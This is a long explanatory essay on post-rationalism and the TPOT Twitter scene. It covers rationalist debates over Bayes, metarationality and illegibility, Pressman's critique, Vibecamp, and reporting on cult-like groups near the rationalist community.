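# Criticism of post-rationalism and TPOT from rationalists, the left and the right

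## What post-rationalism and TPOT are

Post-rationalism is a loose outlook among people who accept some ideas of the rationalist community around the website LessWrong but think that explicit reasoning leaves out intuition, meaning, ritual or social life. These people are called postrats. TPOT, short for "This Part Of Twitter", is a network of Twitter (now X) accounts, along with its group chats and meetups, that jokingly gave itself the name. The two groups overlap so much that outsiders often use the names interchangeably.

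### The two promises of LessWrong

"Rationalist" here means the readers who gathered around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, and has little to do with Descartes. As Tara Isabella Burton recounts in *Rational Magic* (2023), a report for The New Atlantis, Yudkowsky first wrote on Overcoming Bias, a blog that opened in 2006 with the economist Robin Hanson as co-author, and moved to LessWrong in 2009. His several hundred essays, known as the Sequences, deal with evidence, probability and self-deception. He worried most that a hostile artificial intelligence might wipe out humanity. In 2012 community members founded the Berkeley-based Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs courses in reasoning. A year later the psychiatrist who writes as Scott Alexander started Slate Star Codex, the community's other big blog.

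An anonymous critic, in *Why I'm Not A Postrat* (2021), sorts the hopes of those early years into two promises. One was that better reasoning helps people win at life. Around 2011 Yudkowsky wrote to the New York group that members would "invent and test systematic methods for making people awesome". He had already tied rationality to winning in the Sequences, using a decision theory puzzle called Newcomb's problem. A near-perfect predictor offers a player two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take that box alone, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. The contents are fixed before the player chooses, so taking both boxes seems to gain an extra $1,000 either way. Yet people who take only the second box nearly always get $1 million. Yudkowsky sides with them, arguing that a rational person should never have to envy someone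 else's mere choice, and should make the choice that wins.

Rationalists came to distinguish epistemic rationality, which means forming true beliefs, from instrumental rationality, which means acting to get what one wants. Yudkowsky thought the two were tightly linked, so that practice at forming true beliefs would also make people better at getting what they want.

The other promise was that good reasoning could spread, or, in Yudkowsky's phrase, that rationalists could "raise the sanity waterline". His example was a religious scientist. He argued that such a person cannot explicitly understand what counts as evidence and why, because the rules of evidence also apply outside the laboratory. If enough people learned those rules, superstition would decline without anyone having to argue against each belief separately. Yudkowsky also hoped that some readers would give money or working hours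 to his AI institute, and that others would take up causes such as cryonics or careful charity.

### Why some members lost faith

Part of the disappointment was personal. In his talk *Postrationality: An Oral History*, Gordon Seidoh Worley, who was then in the Berkeley scene, describes starting a reading circle with some friends around 2014 and 2015 on how to be rationalists "but actually win". Some people they knew had taken CFAR's courses and, in Worley's words, "still kind of sucked", meaning they were not reaching their goals or improving their lives. The circle concluded that the missing piece was practice: working an insight into one's habits and body after reasoning it out on paper.

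This is a recollection about friends, with no comparison group. When a listener asked whether he had measured his own winning after the change, Worley said he had not. But he rated his average day at nine out of ten, up from three or four fifteen years earlier, and credited much of the improvement to Buddhism. The founding complaint against rationalism and the founding testimony for post-rationalism therefore both rest on personal recollection.

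The anonymous critic also makes an argument in principle, taken from the writer Sonya Mann. True beliefs benefit a person only where they act on them and suffer for being wrong. Everywhere else they gain more by believing whatever is useful or fashionable, so a person bent on winning should sometimes care less about truth. The critic adds that rivals copy whatever works, so a way to win stops working once everyone knows it. Muscles have not become harder to train because athletes have learned to train them, but a performance that won Olympic gold in the 1950s would not qualify an athlete today. This applies strongly to money, status and persuasion, and much less to someone who only wants to get fit, although the critic replies that society as a whole is a contest of this sort.

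People lost faith in the waterline for other reasons. By the critic's account, social media came to reward rage and caricature, and clear thinking attracted attacks. Meanwhile, many published scientific findings failed to replicate. Scott Alexander wrote about a 2014 meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier studies, which used respectable methods and concluded in favour of psychic powers. This made it harder to advise people to follow the evidence. The critic opposed the postrats but shared most of their disillusionment, and this history is one person's reconstruction of a mood.

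Others left a neighbouring movement, effective altruism, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Tyler Alterman, once director of growth at the Centre for Effective Altruism, compared his time there to a vitamin deficiency in an interview with Burton. He had put aside friendship and "useless" creativity because he believed clear thinking required it, and changed his mind after depression and a stress-related illness left him unable to work. He objected to what the programme had done to his life, whether or not it worked.

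### The writers, and what metarationality means

Worley's circle read widely, including a tennis manual that he regards as a Zen book in disguise, a book on improvised theatre, and the psychologist Robert Kegan on stages of adult development. Three living bloggers, Sarah Perry, David Chapman and Venkatesh Rao, mattered more to the wider scene. *A Postrationalist Syllabus*, an annotated reading list by eigenrobot, one of the best-known pseudonymous accounts, ranks Perry as the most important postrationalist writer and Chapman second. Rao's site Ribbonfarm also published Perry, and a commenter on Worley's talk judged Rao by far the most successful of them at gathering a scene.

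Chapman, a former AI researcher, supplied the most worked-out theory. He calls it metarationality, which Worley considers basically the same thing as postrationality. In *Rationality, rationalism, and alternatives*, a chapter of an online book published at Meaningness, Chapman defines "rationality" as systematic, formal methods, such as logic, statistics, a chemistry manual and, to some degree, even a checklist. "Rationalism" is any belief system that exaggerates what those methods can do. Metarationality is the skill of judging which method to use in a given situation and how to adapt it. Chapman argues that this judgement cannot itself be a formal procedure, because no procedure can list in advance everything that might turn out to matter.

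Chapman's everyday example, in Meaningness' *Rationalism's responses to trouble*, is the question of whether there is water in a refrigerator that holds only an eggplant. For someone who is thirsty, the answer is no. For someone in a biology laboratory who wants to store a sample that moisture would ruin, the answer is yes, because the eggplant constantly gives off a little water vapour. The answer depends on the purpose of the question. Matuschak's *In the Cells of the Eggplant*, a set of reading notes on Chapman's book, gives "In what sense?" as the typical metarational reply to any question of the form "Is X true?"

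Chapman argues that the vagueness is partly in the world. There is no exact moment when a rotting eggplant stops being an eggplant, and more measurement would not reveal one. A sceptic can answer that the question was just badly worded, and that "Is there anything to drink?" would have cleared it up. Chapman grants that more precise language often helps. He denies that vagueness makes truth a matter of taste, since an eggplant will not quench anyone's thirst whatever they believe about it.

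Post-rationalism is less radical than its prefix suggests. Chapman accepts that formal methods often work and that people should use them when they fit. He calls rationality and metarationality complementary and says neither can operate without the other. He rejects the stronger claims that rationality is enough for every purpose or that a single master method guarantees the best result, though it is open to dispute how many LessWrong readers ever held them. Drossbucket's *Metarationality*, a sympathetic introduction from 2017, passes on a plainer version of the distinction by a LessWrong commenter called Viliam, in which rationalists keep correcting one map of the world in the hope that it will converge on the truth, while metarationalists keep several maps and switch between them. Drossbucket found this fair as far as it went, but vague, and thought readers could pick it up in plenty of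 other places.

Chapman also says his book neither agrees nor disagrees with the complaint that reason neglects love, poetry and dreams. Many postrats care about that complaint, and Perry's work is closer to their concerns. eigenrobot picks out her essay *What is Ritual?*, which draws on anthropology to explain how behaviour that looks irrational may still do people good. Burton found postrats taking up religious ritual, tarot, meditation and "shadow work", a form of self-examination that is part psychology and part spiritual practice. She also offers a possible motto for the movement, crediting Perry with the line that it is better to be interesting and wrong than right and boring. Burton's source for calling it a motto is "at least one person" familiar with the scene, whom she does not name, which is weak evidence that postrats in general believe it.

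### From blogs to Twitter

The origin of the word is disputed. Worley believes he introduced "postrationality" to his circle and says he soon regretted it. A commenter replied that the blogger Darcey Riley was already writing about postrationality in 2014 and credited someone else with inventing the word. The commenter added that Scott Alexander's map of the rationalist blogs from that year included Chapman and Ribbonfarm. Worley conceded that his memory was one data point. Several small groups seem to have arrived at similar ideas at about the same time and then found each other online.

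Post-rationalists found each other mostly on Twitter. In the preface to a collection of his tweets, Venkatesh Rao says Perry instigated what people came to call postrat Twitter. Rao's blog was a landmark for insiders in the mid-2010s, and people he met on Twitter wrote for it and came to its annual gathering, Refactor Camp. By his account, TPOT is partly a descendant of postrat Twitter and emerged towards 2018. *Postrat-tpot*, an entry in Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture, traces the label "postrat" on Twitter to 2016 and places TPOT's growth around the coronavirus pandemic. The dates are compatible if a small scene already existed when lockdowns sent far more people online. Burton adds that Twitter's recommendations were already introducing postrats to old-school rationalists, and that isolation made many of them want company in person.

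In *Christine's Guide to (one of many) TPOT(s)*, a participant's handbook, christineist (2022) advises newcomers to make friends by replying to strangers' tweets, waiting for a few good exchanges, moving to private messages and then suggesting a video call. Local group chats in San Francisco, New York and other cities announced events. In spring 2022 the scene held VibeCamp, a gathering for people who knew each other from Twitter, and organisers planned another for the following year. christineist calls TPOT "real(ish)" and warns that it contains clashing subcultures and people who hate each other.

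### Ideas, network and audience

A critic of "the postrats" may be targeting a set of ideas, a social network or a wider audience. The ideas include Chapman's account of metarationality, which a reader can accept without having a Twitter account. The social network consists of people who message each other and travel to VibeCamp, regardless of their views on epistemology. The audience is much larger and follows some of the same accounts. Criticism of the ideas should be based on the essays, and criticism of conduct on evidence of what particular people did. Following an account shows little beyond interest.

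The three do not always overlap in practice. Know Your Meme lists Rao among the prominent people of TPOT, citing Jacob Falkovich's LessWrong post *Explaining the Twitter Postrat Scene*. Rao says he has many friends in TPOT but never saw himself as part of it, being a generation removed and "politically a world away". He also says Ribbonfarm was added to the scene's founding story afterwards, mainly because of Perry. Burton mentions the account Zero H. P. Lovecraft, which had 98,000 followers in 2023 and was popular with postrats, though its owner had rejected the label. @_holyweather made a similar distinction in a 2022 Twitter thread, *SimClusters*, named after a system that groups accounts by their overlapping followers. @_holyweather thinks some clusters contain smaller groups with real affinity, which are closer to communities, and also describes how people who merely wanted to belong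 took up a group's joking name in earnest.

Nobody decides who belongs to TPOT. It has no membership test and no central forum like the rationalists' LessWrong. When someone complained about awkward guests at Vibecamp in 2023, the account @VividVoid_ replied that "the only criteria for inclusion is that you resonate with us". Alterman, who called the wider milieu the "metatribe", claimed that it had political opinions without being left, right or centre. Reading lists don't define the scene either. *tpot lore & canon* (christineist 2024) disclaims any attempt to represent all of it and links to more than a dozen rival lists. Its entries include the Sequences, loving-kindness meditation, effective altruism and the new-right writer Curtis Yarvin, so it makes sense as a record of what people talked about but not as a statement of belief.

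eigenrobot turns the difficulty into a joke, opening the syllabus with the announcement that post-rationalism "does not, has not, and never will exist". A few paragraphs later comes a perfectly definite description: an attempt to keep the best fruits of rationalism, abandon the worst, and return to ordinary people. There is even a "core canon", although it includes Robin Hanson and Scott Alexander, neither of whom eigenrobot counts as a postrationalist. Yudkowsky had joked in 2020 that postrats were "way too post" to have a thesis. The author of *Why I'm Not A Postrat* thinks they do have one and hide it on purpose, a habit the scene calls illegibility. The term comes from the idea that states must be able to read a society before they can tax and control it, so that being hard to read is a defence. The critic tells this as the story of an imagined reader of the Sequences who turns quiet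 and ironic after seeing good suggestions misused, and quotes no postrat who gave that as a motive.

Worley understands postrationality as something a person can reach only by going through rationalist training. He thinks some of the confusion arises because an outsider who hears "integrate your understanding into your body" cannot easily tell whether the speaker has moved past formal reasoning or never learned it. He says he regretted the word because it lets people who never learned formal reasoning pass as postrationalists.

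## The rationalist case: vagueness and bad reasoning, 2013 to 2026

Rationalists have accused postrats of having no thesis, repeating what Yudkowsky had already written, giving people an excuse to deceive themselves, and being obscure on purpose. Different critics made these charges over more than a decade. The charges can't all be true, because postrats must have a thesis if they are repeating Yudkowsky's or hiding their own. Most of the evidence comes from LessWrong comment threads, where the defenders often conceded many of the critics' points.

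### Bayes, toolboxes and laws

The argument began over Bayes' theorem, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief. Many rationalists treated it as a model for good thinking in general. Chapman called this "pop Bayesianism" and complained that its proponents claimed far more for the formula than it could do. Scott Alexander replied in 2013 that the label referred to the habit of holding beliefs with degrees of confidence and adjusting them as evidence comes in. He contrasted this with treating every claim as either true or false, and with deciding that nobody can know anything.

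A LessWrong commenter later summarised Chapman's case in three points: Bayes' theorem can be used to weigh hypotheses but not to invent new ones, it gives no guidance on when to abandon a whole framework, and no human being has the computing power to apply it to anything complicated. Alexander's defence is compatible with all three, since a person can hold beliefs by degrees without thinking that the theorem is all that reasoning requires. Another commenter complained that people who say Bayes can't do everything rarely name a method for what it can't do.

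Yudkowsky answered Chapman in 2018 by separating "toolbox" thinking from "law" thinking. A toolbox thinker picks whichever method suits the job, while a law thinker asks what any correct answer must satisfy, even if nobody can calculate it. His example, quoted in *Why I'm Not A Postrat*, is thermodynamics, which still holds for a tennis player who has no reason to think about it. He recommended both, depending on the circumstances, which is close to Chapman's metarationality. The remaining dispute is whether good reasoning has laws that hold even where people cannot use them.

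This only partly supports the critics who say post-rationalism added nothing, because Yudkowsky wrote it years after the Sequences and in reply to Chapman. The Sequences themselves are more ambiguous. In one essay, Yudkowsky admires Einstein for working out general relativity from an armchair and using the orbit of Mercury only as a check, which can leave a reader thinking that the right method is enough. In another, a fictional teacher warns his students that everything he taught them is incomplete. Worley thinks most readers came away as positivists, by which he means people who believe they can establish how likely any statement is to be true. He blames Yudkowsky for not stressing the warnings enough.

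### Worley's outline

Worley wrote *Outline of Metarationality* (2018) after a Facebook discussion that year led to a challenge to describe postrationality without contrasting it with rationality. He starts from an old puzzle in philosophy, the problem of the criterion. People need a test to tell true beliefs from false ones, but they must already know some truths to know that the test works. Worley concludes that everyone has to start from a guess, and that people must choose it because it serves some purpose, since nobody can choose it for being true. He therefore gives truth no special standing and argues that a compelling story may sometimes be a better guide to creating the world one wants.

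Worley's outline had been on LessWrong for two years when Yudkowsky joked in a December 2020 tweet that there was no postrat thesis for critics to summarise. The outline has premises and a conclusion, and readers had disputed them in about 150 comments. But Worley said he was unsure whether other metarationalists would agree with him, so the joke is partly fair to the movement as a whole. Viliam had made a related complaint in 2017, in the comment that Drossbucket took up, that the prefix "post-" is just a claim to be smarter than somebody. Yudkowsky, after all, never called his use of Bayes' theorem "post-mathematics". Worley's outline does little to answer this complaint, since it places rationalists at the fourth stage of Kegan's scheme of adult development and metarationalists at the fifth.

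The user jessicata objected that a person cannot know what is useful without knowing something about reality, so Worley had replaced one question with another that is no easier. jessicata also suggested a procedure that doesn't require solving the puzzle, in which a person becomes familiar with a thing, describes it in several ways, checks the descriptions against experience, and repairs the ones that fail. A description that survives may well be useful, but mostly because it is accurate. Worley conceded much of this, agreeing that truth matters so much to almost any purpose that it tends to dominate. jessicata suspected they might disagree only about wording.

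nshepperd was less accommodating and called the philosophy "poisonous and harmful". Nobody can be completely certain what is true, nshepperd argued, but nobody can be completely certain what is useful either, so the doubt gives no reason to prefer usefulness. Errors also compound. A person who adopts a false belief because it seems useful will rely on it when judging whether the next belief is useful, and will go wrong more often. Worley called this a straw man, because anyone with a purpose still has to deal with reality. Yet he granted that his ideas are dangerous for people who are not already rationalists. nshepperd answered that past training protects nobody, since a person who stops seeking truth has stopped being a rationalist.

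Kaj Sotala, who defended a milder version of Worley's view, told a story about a man who dances for rain. It rains on seven days out of ten, and a sceptic points out that this is the rainy season. The man replies that his people dance every day in the rainy season and never in the dry one, so the dancing must cause the season. Each finds his theory confirmed, and Sotala concluded that people always judge evidence through models that may be faulty. nshepperd found this elementary, and argued that simpler explanations tend to be right in our universe, which is why experiments work, whether or not anyone has an argument for simplicity that would persuade every possible mind. Sotala replied that this was very close to the distinction he had been trying to draw.

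Worley handled the same point badly. He argued that a reliable test of truth would produce arguments that could convince even rocks, which is absurd, and he took this as a reason to think no such test exists. Said Achmiz replied that finding the truth and persuading somebody of it are separate matters. Another commenter imagined a magic eight ball that correctly answers "true" or "false" to any statement. It would be a perfect test, but a person who had never heard of it would learn nothing from it. Worley eventually told nshepperd that he had no energy to continue. The surviving thread is missing at least two comments, one of them by nshepperd, that Worley considered unproductive and deleted.

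### The request for a practical difference

Achmiz asked what a person gains by "going 'postrationalist'" and reported never having seen a satisfactory answer. Worley said that it depends on what the person needs, just as a pharmacologist needs to know more biochemistry than Worley does. This explains why Worley studies the question, but it doesn't give other people a reason to study it.

Sotala tried to supply an example, a well-prepared speaker who will do well if she expects to do well and badly if she expects to do badly. Either expectation would come true, so she cannot choose between them by asking which is true, and she may as well pick the one that leads to a better talk. Achmiz answered that she should hold the single accurate belief, that the talk depends on her confidence, and then calm her nerves, for example by exercising beforehand. This answer handles the case without a new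 theory of truth, although the speaker still does what Sotala wanted and makes herself confident for the sake of the talk.

Sotala then admitted that ordinary rationalism could justify every example he had thought of. He could not name an action or prediction that needed the postrationalist theory, and he thought the separate label did everyone a disservice. Because he was defending post-rationalism, his admission is the best evidence in the thread that it repeats what rationalists already believed.

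Achmiz suspected a motte-and-bailey, which means defending a modest claim when challenged while otherwise relying on a much bolder one. The modest claim was that people sensibly use Newton's physics where it is accurate enough, though Einstein's is more accurate. The bolder one concerned "mythic mode", a practice described by the LessWrong writer Valentine, in which people look at their lives as though living in a myth. Sotala answered that some versions of mythic mode are sensible and others are "just crazy".

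Achmiz also answered the claim that metarationality is hard to put into words. A cook who cannot explain a recipe can still bake a pie, Achmiz argued, but if nobody can state or demonstrate a philosophical insight, even the person who claims to have it has no good reason to believe it exists. Someone pointed out that people can tell when they feel better, even if outsiders see little change. *Gnostic Rationality*, a defence of knowledge gained through direct experience, admits that others may dismiss its adherents as confused or self-deceptive. Worley's days have improved, which is a real benefit, but it is better evidence for meditation than for a theory of truth.

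One commenter had read a lot of Chapman's work and given up on its "perpetual jam-tomorrow deferral" of any plain statement. The commenter also dismissed Chapman's example of counting the water in an eggplant as water in the refrigerator, since even a child knows that a thirsty person is asking about something to drink. A defender replied that this understanding was what needed explaining, because people work out what a question means without effort, and in 2018 nobody knew how to build a machine that did the same. Language models now handle such questions routinely, but they learned to do so from examples, without anyone writing down the rule, so their success does not settle the argument.

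### Self-delusion and fake frameworks

The harshest charge came around 2020, when a LessWrong user, apparently Czynski, called post-rationalism "nothing but systematized self-delusion" and said almost any postrat would admit as much in nicer words. The other side asked for quotations, but the critic gave none, not wanting to prolong the discussion. Worley's remark about compelling stories is the closest thing to evidence for the charge, but he explicitly denied that people may believe whatever they like.

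Another participant found the whole quarrel tribal, arguing that postrats are rationalists with different tastes and different hunches about what will prove useful, and that both sides exaggerate the philosophical gap. The participant's one real worry was about "fake frameworks", models that people use while knowing they are not literally true. The participant thought LessWrong writers could explore these for years, as long as somebody eventually worked out what was true in them and where they failed. That condition is a better test for self-deception than whether somebody uses tarot or talks about myths, because a person who intends to check a framework, and says so, is experimenting with it.

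### Pressman's essay

The longest rationalist attack is *Why I'm Not A Postrat*, an anonymous draft from December 2021 that also supplied much of the history of disillusionment. Its author is almost certainly John David Pressman, because the essay introduces one of his tweets with "as I've written before". He never finished it, and one gap is marked only "stuff happens here". Pressman disagrees with Yudkowsky about the missing thesis and identifies three ideas that he thinks cover 90% of what postrats are about: that a person determined to win should sometimes prefer false beliefs, that universal laws do not exist, and that the rationalist outlook is too negative and too utilitarian, a complaint with Buddhist roots.

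Pressman concedes much of Sonya Mann's argument that caring about truth can leave people worse off, and calls "rationality is winning" one of the biggest mistakes in the Sequences. But he denies that people are better off not knowing. As a teenager during the 2008 housing crash, he watched adults refuse to acknowledge problems that were hurting them and everyone around them. He argues that someone who lives alone may get away with a comforting delusion, but the parent of a newborn makes decisions that another person's future depends on.

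Pressman accuses postrats of a motte-and-bailey about universal laws. Their modest claim is that no formal method gives a complete account of how to think well. He finds this obvious, because every formal method he knows is less general than the brain that uses it, so people will always have to make up for its gaps. Their bold claim is that all knowledge is local and that general insight is a trick of modern authority. Pressman quotes no postrat who puts it so strongly, and he notes that Chapman accepts that two and two make four. The accusation may fit some people on Twitter, but Pressman does not show that it fits Chapman, the movement's main theorist.

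The suspicion of general principles owes something to James Scott's book *Seeing Like a State*, in which governments replace messy but productive peasant farms with tidy grids that are easier to tax. Pressman argues that general principles can also protect people from the powerful. Without them, he argues, every subject would resemble a catalogue of past events, which a person could learn only one fact at a time. A labourer could never check the claims of a public health expert who had spent decades on the catalogue, and she would have no recourse if the experts were corrupt. This is a good reply to the claim that general knowledge serves only the powerful, but it doesn't refute Scott's own cases, in which officials did harm by imposing bad generalisations on farmers who knew better.

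### A table and a program

Pressman supports his case for general principles with the parity function, which returns 1 if a string of ones and zeros has an odd number of ones and 0 if it has an even number. So 1110 gives 1 and 0110 gives 0. A table of the answers for every 16-digit string would have 2^16, or 65,536, rows. Each row needs 16 bits for the string and one for the answer, so the table takes 1,114,112 bits, or 136 kilobytes. Pressman's program for generating the table takes 430 bytes, less than a three-hundredth as much. A table for 32-digit strings would fill nearly 18 gigabytes, but the program would only need a different number in its last line.

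Some things have no such shortcut. There are 2^n possible records of n coin flips but only 2^n − 1 shorter binary strings, so no reversible code can shorten every record. Pressman therefore thinks people should ask how compressible the world is, rather than whether science is unified. Physicists describe a huge range of events with a few equations, which suggests that much of the world is very compressible. He compares the table to a Babylonian library recording which buildings stood and which fell. Greek mathematics replaced much of that memorised lore with principles, and students could eventually learn engineering in a few years.

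Parity is a convenient choice, because it has a very short rule, while a friendship or a career may have none. Pressman says people should use formal systems where they work and fall back on intuition where they fail, and that much of daily life should not involve systems at all. He doesn't claim that one explicit method can replace human judgement. Chapman could agree with nearly all of this.

### Illegibility

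Pressman compares describing postrats to "nailing jello to a wall" and charges that they are obscure on purpose. One defender in the 2018 thread gave this charge some support by calling metarationality "a purposely slippery concept". It is less clear whether Worley was being obscure on purpose. He declined when Achmiz asked him to link to definitions of his technical terms, but he had said from the start that he was short of time.

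Pressman's main objection to illegibility is that it protects nobody. A pseudonym and a cryptic biography may fool a human reader, but Twitter records whom each account follows and what it likes, and a few matrix operations on that record will reveal a social circle. He compares postrats with Lenin, who evaded the Tsar's police with coded letters, safe houses and a paid organisation, and doubts that anybody today would go to so much trouble. He also claims, without offering evidence, that Twitter was using such methods to break up cliques slowly enough to escape notice. The technical point is sound without that claim, but it applies only to companies and governments with access to the data. A postrat who just wants to put off hostile strangers may find that irony works well enough.

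### Explaining beliefs by feelings

Some postrats attribute rationalists' beliefs to their state of mind, and critics object that this avoids the argument. Valentine's 2022 LessWrong post *Here's the exit* is a clear example, because it attributes alarm about AI to inner distress. Even if this were true of every alarmed reader, it would not show that AI is safe, since frightened people are sometimes right about the danger. The diagnosis could still be useful. Sotala had described finding that beliefs he considered obvious were really emotional attachments, which he noticed only because he decided to investigate them. Someone who suspects the same about their fear of AI has a reason to review the evidence, though doing so may make them more worried.

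Qiaochu Yuan, a former mathematics PhD student, kept the two questions apart in a tweet of January 2021. Yuan described a postrationalist as someone recovering from the all-consuming ideas of the rationalist world, and added that one can't refute those ideas just by saying that human-level AI is impossible. Pressman quotes the tweet, then psychologises too, bringing up Yuan's depression in graduate school and saying that arguments against universal laws are usually excuses made after a change of belief. He also admits that a lifelong grudge fuels his essay, though neither the grudge nor Yuan's depression affects whether Pressman is right about compression.

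### Vibestemics

In 2026 Worley tried again with a new word, "vibestemics", from "vibes" and "epistemics". In his sense, a vibe embodies what a person cares about. People want an accurate picture of the world because it is useful, and what counts as useful depends on what they care about, so he concludes that truth itself rests on care. He allows that the short version sounds handwavy and says the full argument takes about 10,000 words of his forthcoming book, *Fundamental Uncertainty*. As it stands, the last step does not follow, because what people care about determines which questions they ask and how much accuracy they need, but does not make their picture accurate. jessicata had found much the same gap in the 2018 outline, which Worley no longer fully endorses.

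The new essay is clearer about what postrats are supposed to do differently. Worley argues that rationalists prize consistency and leave out whatever they cannot fit in, while postrats prize completeness and use other ways of knowing where explicit reasoning falls short. He admits that this can go badly wrong and leave a person with "rationality minus the guardrails". A commenter with some experience of TPOT meetups thought it usually did go wrong. To the commenter, the people there seemed to be ordinary rationalists, people who gave little thought to how they knew things, or believers in astrology and UFOs who had gained nothing from these beliefs. Worley shared this low opinion of postrats' reasoning.

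Another commenter described a better kind of postrat: a rationalist who can act on knowledge that is hard to put into words, and who knows when to trust a feeling over an argument. That is a recognisable difference in behaviour, but Pressman recommends the same thing, and Worley granted that some people would just call it rationality. He insisted that actual rationalists still go wrong in predictable ways. If so, he should be able to predict some of their mistakes, and a reader who already agreed with much of his view asked for roughly that. The reader wrote that the natural response to "There's water in an eggplant" is "Yes, and?", but that it would be different to show someone's life falling apart because of things they systematically failed to see. Worley replied that he preferred building abstractions to giving examples, and that this was a weakness. He recommended Kegan, some memoirs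 and two chapters of his own book, which do not mention rationalists by name.

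## The scene as a community: cliques, cult accusations and the use of religion, from 2020

Worley's critics were responding to essays, but once people from TPOT began to camp, meditate and dance together, critics could also judge the community. Some participants complained of cliques, and there were accusations that the scene was a cult. Pressman linked psychedelics and badly learned meditation to breakdowns among his friends. Religious writers objected that postrats wanted the benefits of religion without asking whether any of it was true.

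### In-jokes and large accounts

Complaints about cliques came largely from inside the scene. The 2022 Twitter thread *SimClusters* describes how popular accounts produce jokes and memes that reveal who "gets it" and gradually create a status hierarchy, even if nobody intends it. The thread's author partly blamed the Twitter grouping system it is named after. The author suspected, without hard evidence, that Twitter filled people's feeds mainly from their own cluster, so they saw the same few accounts every day and felt they were in a community.

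People's egos then clash. Some leave because they are bored and others because they are ostracised, and newcomers change whatever remains. The author had seen this happen repeatedly on Twitter, each time among people who thought it was new, so the fault is probably not unique to postrats.

*Shitposting Hangover*, an essay a participant wrote after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, made a more pointed complaint. It said that small accounts chose topics to please large ones, and that people known for independent thinking pandered to whichever account was in fashion. It also said that members who had found their friends moved the good conversations into private chats, and that others ridiculed unorthodox opinions from outsiders. The participant claimed that unhappy members spoke up only in private messages and on alternative accounts, because they gained nothing by complaining openly. Outsiders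 can't check that, but the essay is itself an open complaint and thanks several people for their feedback, so public criticism was at least possible.

### Arriving alone at Vibecamp

In *Why Vibecamp* (2024), mattiasinspace recalls worrying before the first Vibecamp, held in Texas in 2022, that he would "bump uselessly against pre-existing cliques" and go home alone. This did happen to some campers, but he kept meeting other people who were wandering around without a group.

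At every camp, nearly everyone he met claimed to be an outsider to TPOT, including people who clearly led it. He found this charming, and it probably puts newcomers at ease. It could also make the leaders' influence harder to challenge, because they don't admit to having it.

In *157*, a 2023 issue of his newsletter, Shen describes attending the second camp, in Maryland, without a close group of friends. He was an executive coach who had just left Meta, and he felt adjacent to the scene. He sat down with strangers in the mess hall and talked about handstands, healthcare and burnout. He also tried Authentic Relating, a set of structured conversation games, and felt he understood strangers within minutes. About a hundred people did a loving-kindness meditation that gradually turned into a dance party. Rosenstock (2023) went to a similar gathering, Jesscamp, a few weeks later. He doesn't call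 himself a post-rationalist, and some of his opinions differ from mainstream TPOT's, but he was curious about the people.

An outsider could therefore get in, though these accounts can't show how often it happened. A professional coach may find it easier than a shy person to talk to strangers, and Shen also ran into a former client and an old friend. People who went home disappointed have less reason to write about it. *Why Vibecamp* also ends with the deadline for buying tickets to the next camp.

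Vibecamp's organisers have turned away or ejected people for past or present conduct. They have also drawn criticism for failing to exclude others, notably the new-right writer Curtis Yarvin, who left the second camp after one night. The event was still running in June 2025, when the podcast Neomania recorded interviews there, despite observers' repeated predictions that such rows would end it.

### What would make it a cult

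mattiasinspace writes that "No centre means no cult", but doesn't name anyone who had made the accusation. A cult-like group, in the ordinary sense, has a leader whose judgement replaces the members' own. It also isolates members from other people, controls how they live, and makes it hard to leave. A group can have some of these features without the others, so Clearer Thinking's online cult assessment covers fifteen traits and lets people rate a group anywhere from 0% to 100% a cult.

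The most detailed evidence on how cult-like groups form concerns rationalists, and none of the groups it covers is part of TPOT. Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025) draws on interviews with ten people associated with groups in or near the rationalist community. Brennan is a rationalist and knows several of the interviewees socially, which gave unusual access but less distance from the subject. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. The most famous, nicknamed the Zizians, is linked to six violent deaths. The leader of another, a Burning Man camp called Black Lotus, taught that everyone outside the group acted from hidden selfish motives.

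The slogan about having no centre fails for a third group, Leverage Research. Former members told Brennan that it had no single wrongdoer. Its researchers examined one another's minds in "debugging" sessions that could last six hours, and a trainer who broke someone down might be having panic attacks from her own sessions. They lived together, which seemed a reasonable way to save money, and mostly socialised and dated within the group. Leverage handled their meals, transport and mail. Many ended up depending on one organisation for work, housing, therapy and friendship, though nobody had planned to isolate them. The research teams kept secrets from each other, so the healthier teams could not correct the rest. Some researchers began using "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that pass between people, and many later believed that the occult was a real way to manipulate the subconscious.

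Brennan asked people what they had done all day. Members of the bad groups remembered tense conversations about each other's psychology, some of them ten hours long. One was about whether eating the last chip showed selfish intentions. At Benton House, an intense rationalist group house that worked out well, people learned to drive and found programming jobs. Even within Leverage, the team that was building a cryptocurrency did better than the teams that spent their time debugging each other. Brennan argues that people can see when a practical goal fails, which keeps their beliefs in touch with reality, while a theory about a housemate's motives may never be tested that way.

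TPOT as a whole has few of these features. A Vibecamp lasts a few days, and tpot wiki's *Gatherings* lists 2024 events in Turkey, Australia, England, the Netherlands, Germany and the United States, run by many different organisers. Someone who tires of the scene can stop posting, though they would lose some friends and invitations. Brennan also blames part of the damage on the belief that the fate of humanity depended on the group, which made members frantic about their own shortcomings. Many postrats had left rationalism or effective altruism to escape that kind of pressure.

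Postrats do, however, share the interest in healing and the inner life that Brennan warns about. A conversation game with strangers at a camp involves very little of this, but a teacher with a few devoted students, or a house where everyone analyses everyone else, could become cult-like while the rest of TPOT carried on as usual on Twitter. People who attended for a long weekend would not necessarily know. Leverage shows that this can happen, but not that it has happened in TPOT.

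Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, objects to the word for another reason in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (MIRI is Yudkowsky's AI institute). Taylor argues that calling Leverage a cult makes it seem much worse than anything that could happen at a normal company. One of Brennan's interviewees similarly guessed that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, just more interestingly so. Confirming either Brennan's title or this guess would require comparing how often different communities produce abusive groups.

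### Yuan's reversal of the charge

According to Pressman, Qiaochu Yuan called LessWrong, MIRI and CFAR, the group postrats had left, an unhealthy cult in a January 2021 Twitter thread. In the same thread, Yuan described a postrationalist as someone in recovery.

Yuan had given a fuller explanation in a comment on the LessWrong post *The Relationship Between the Village and the Mission*. The village is the community where people look after each other, and the mission is the effort to save the world. Yuan had mostly given up on the Berkeley rationalists as a village. Yuan thought that the people who moved to Berkeley were selected for being bad at village life, and that something was deeply "toxic / dysfunctional" in the community, partly because of what the mission did to people's minds.

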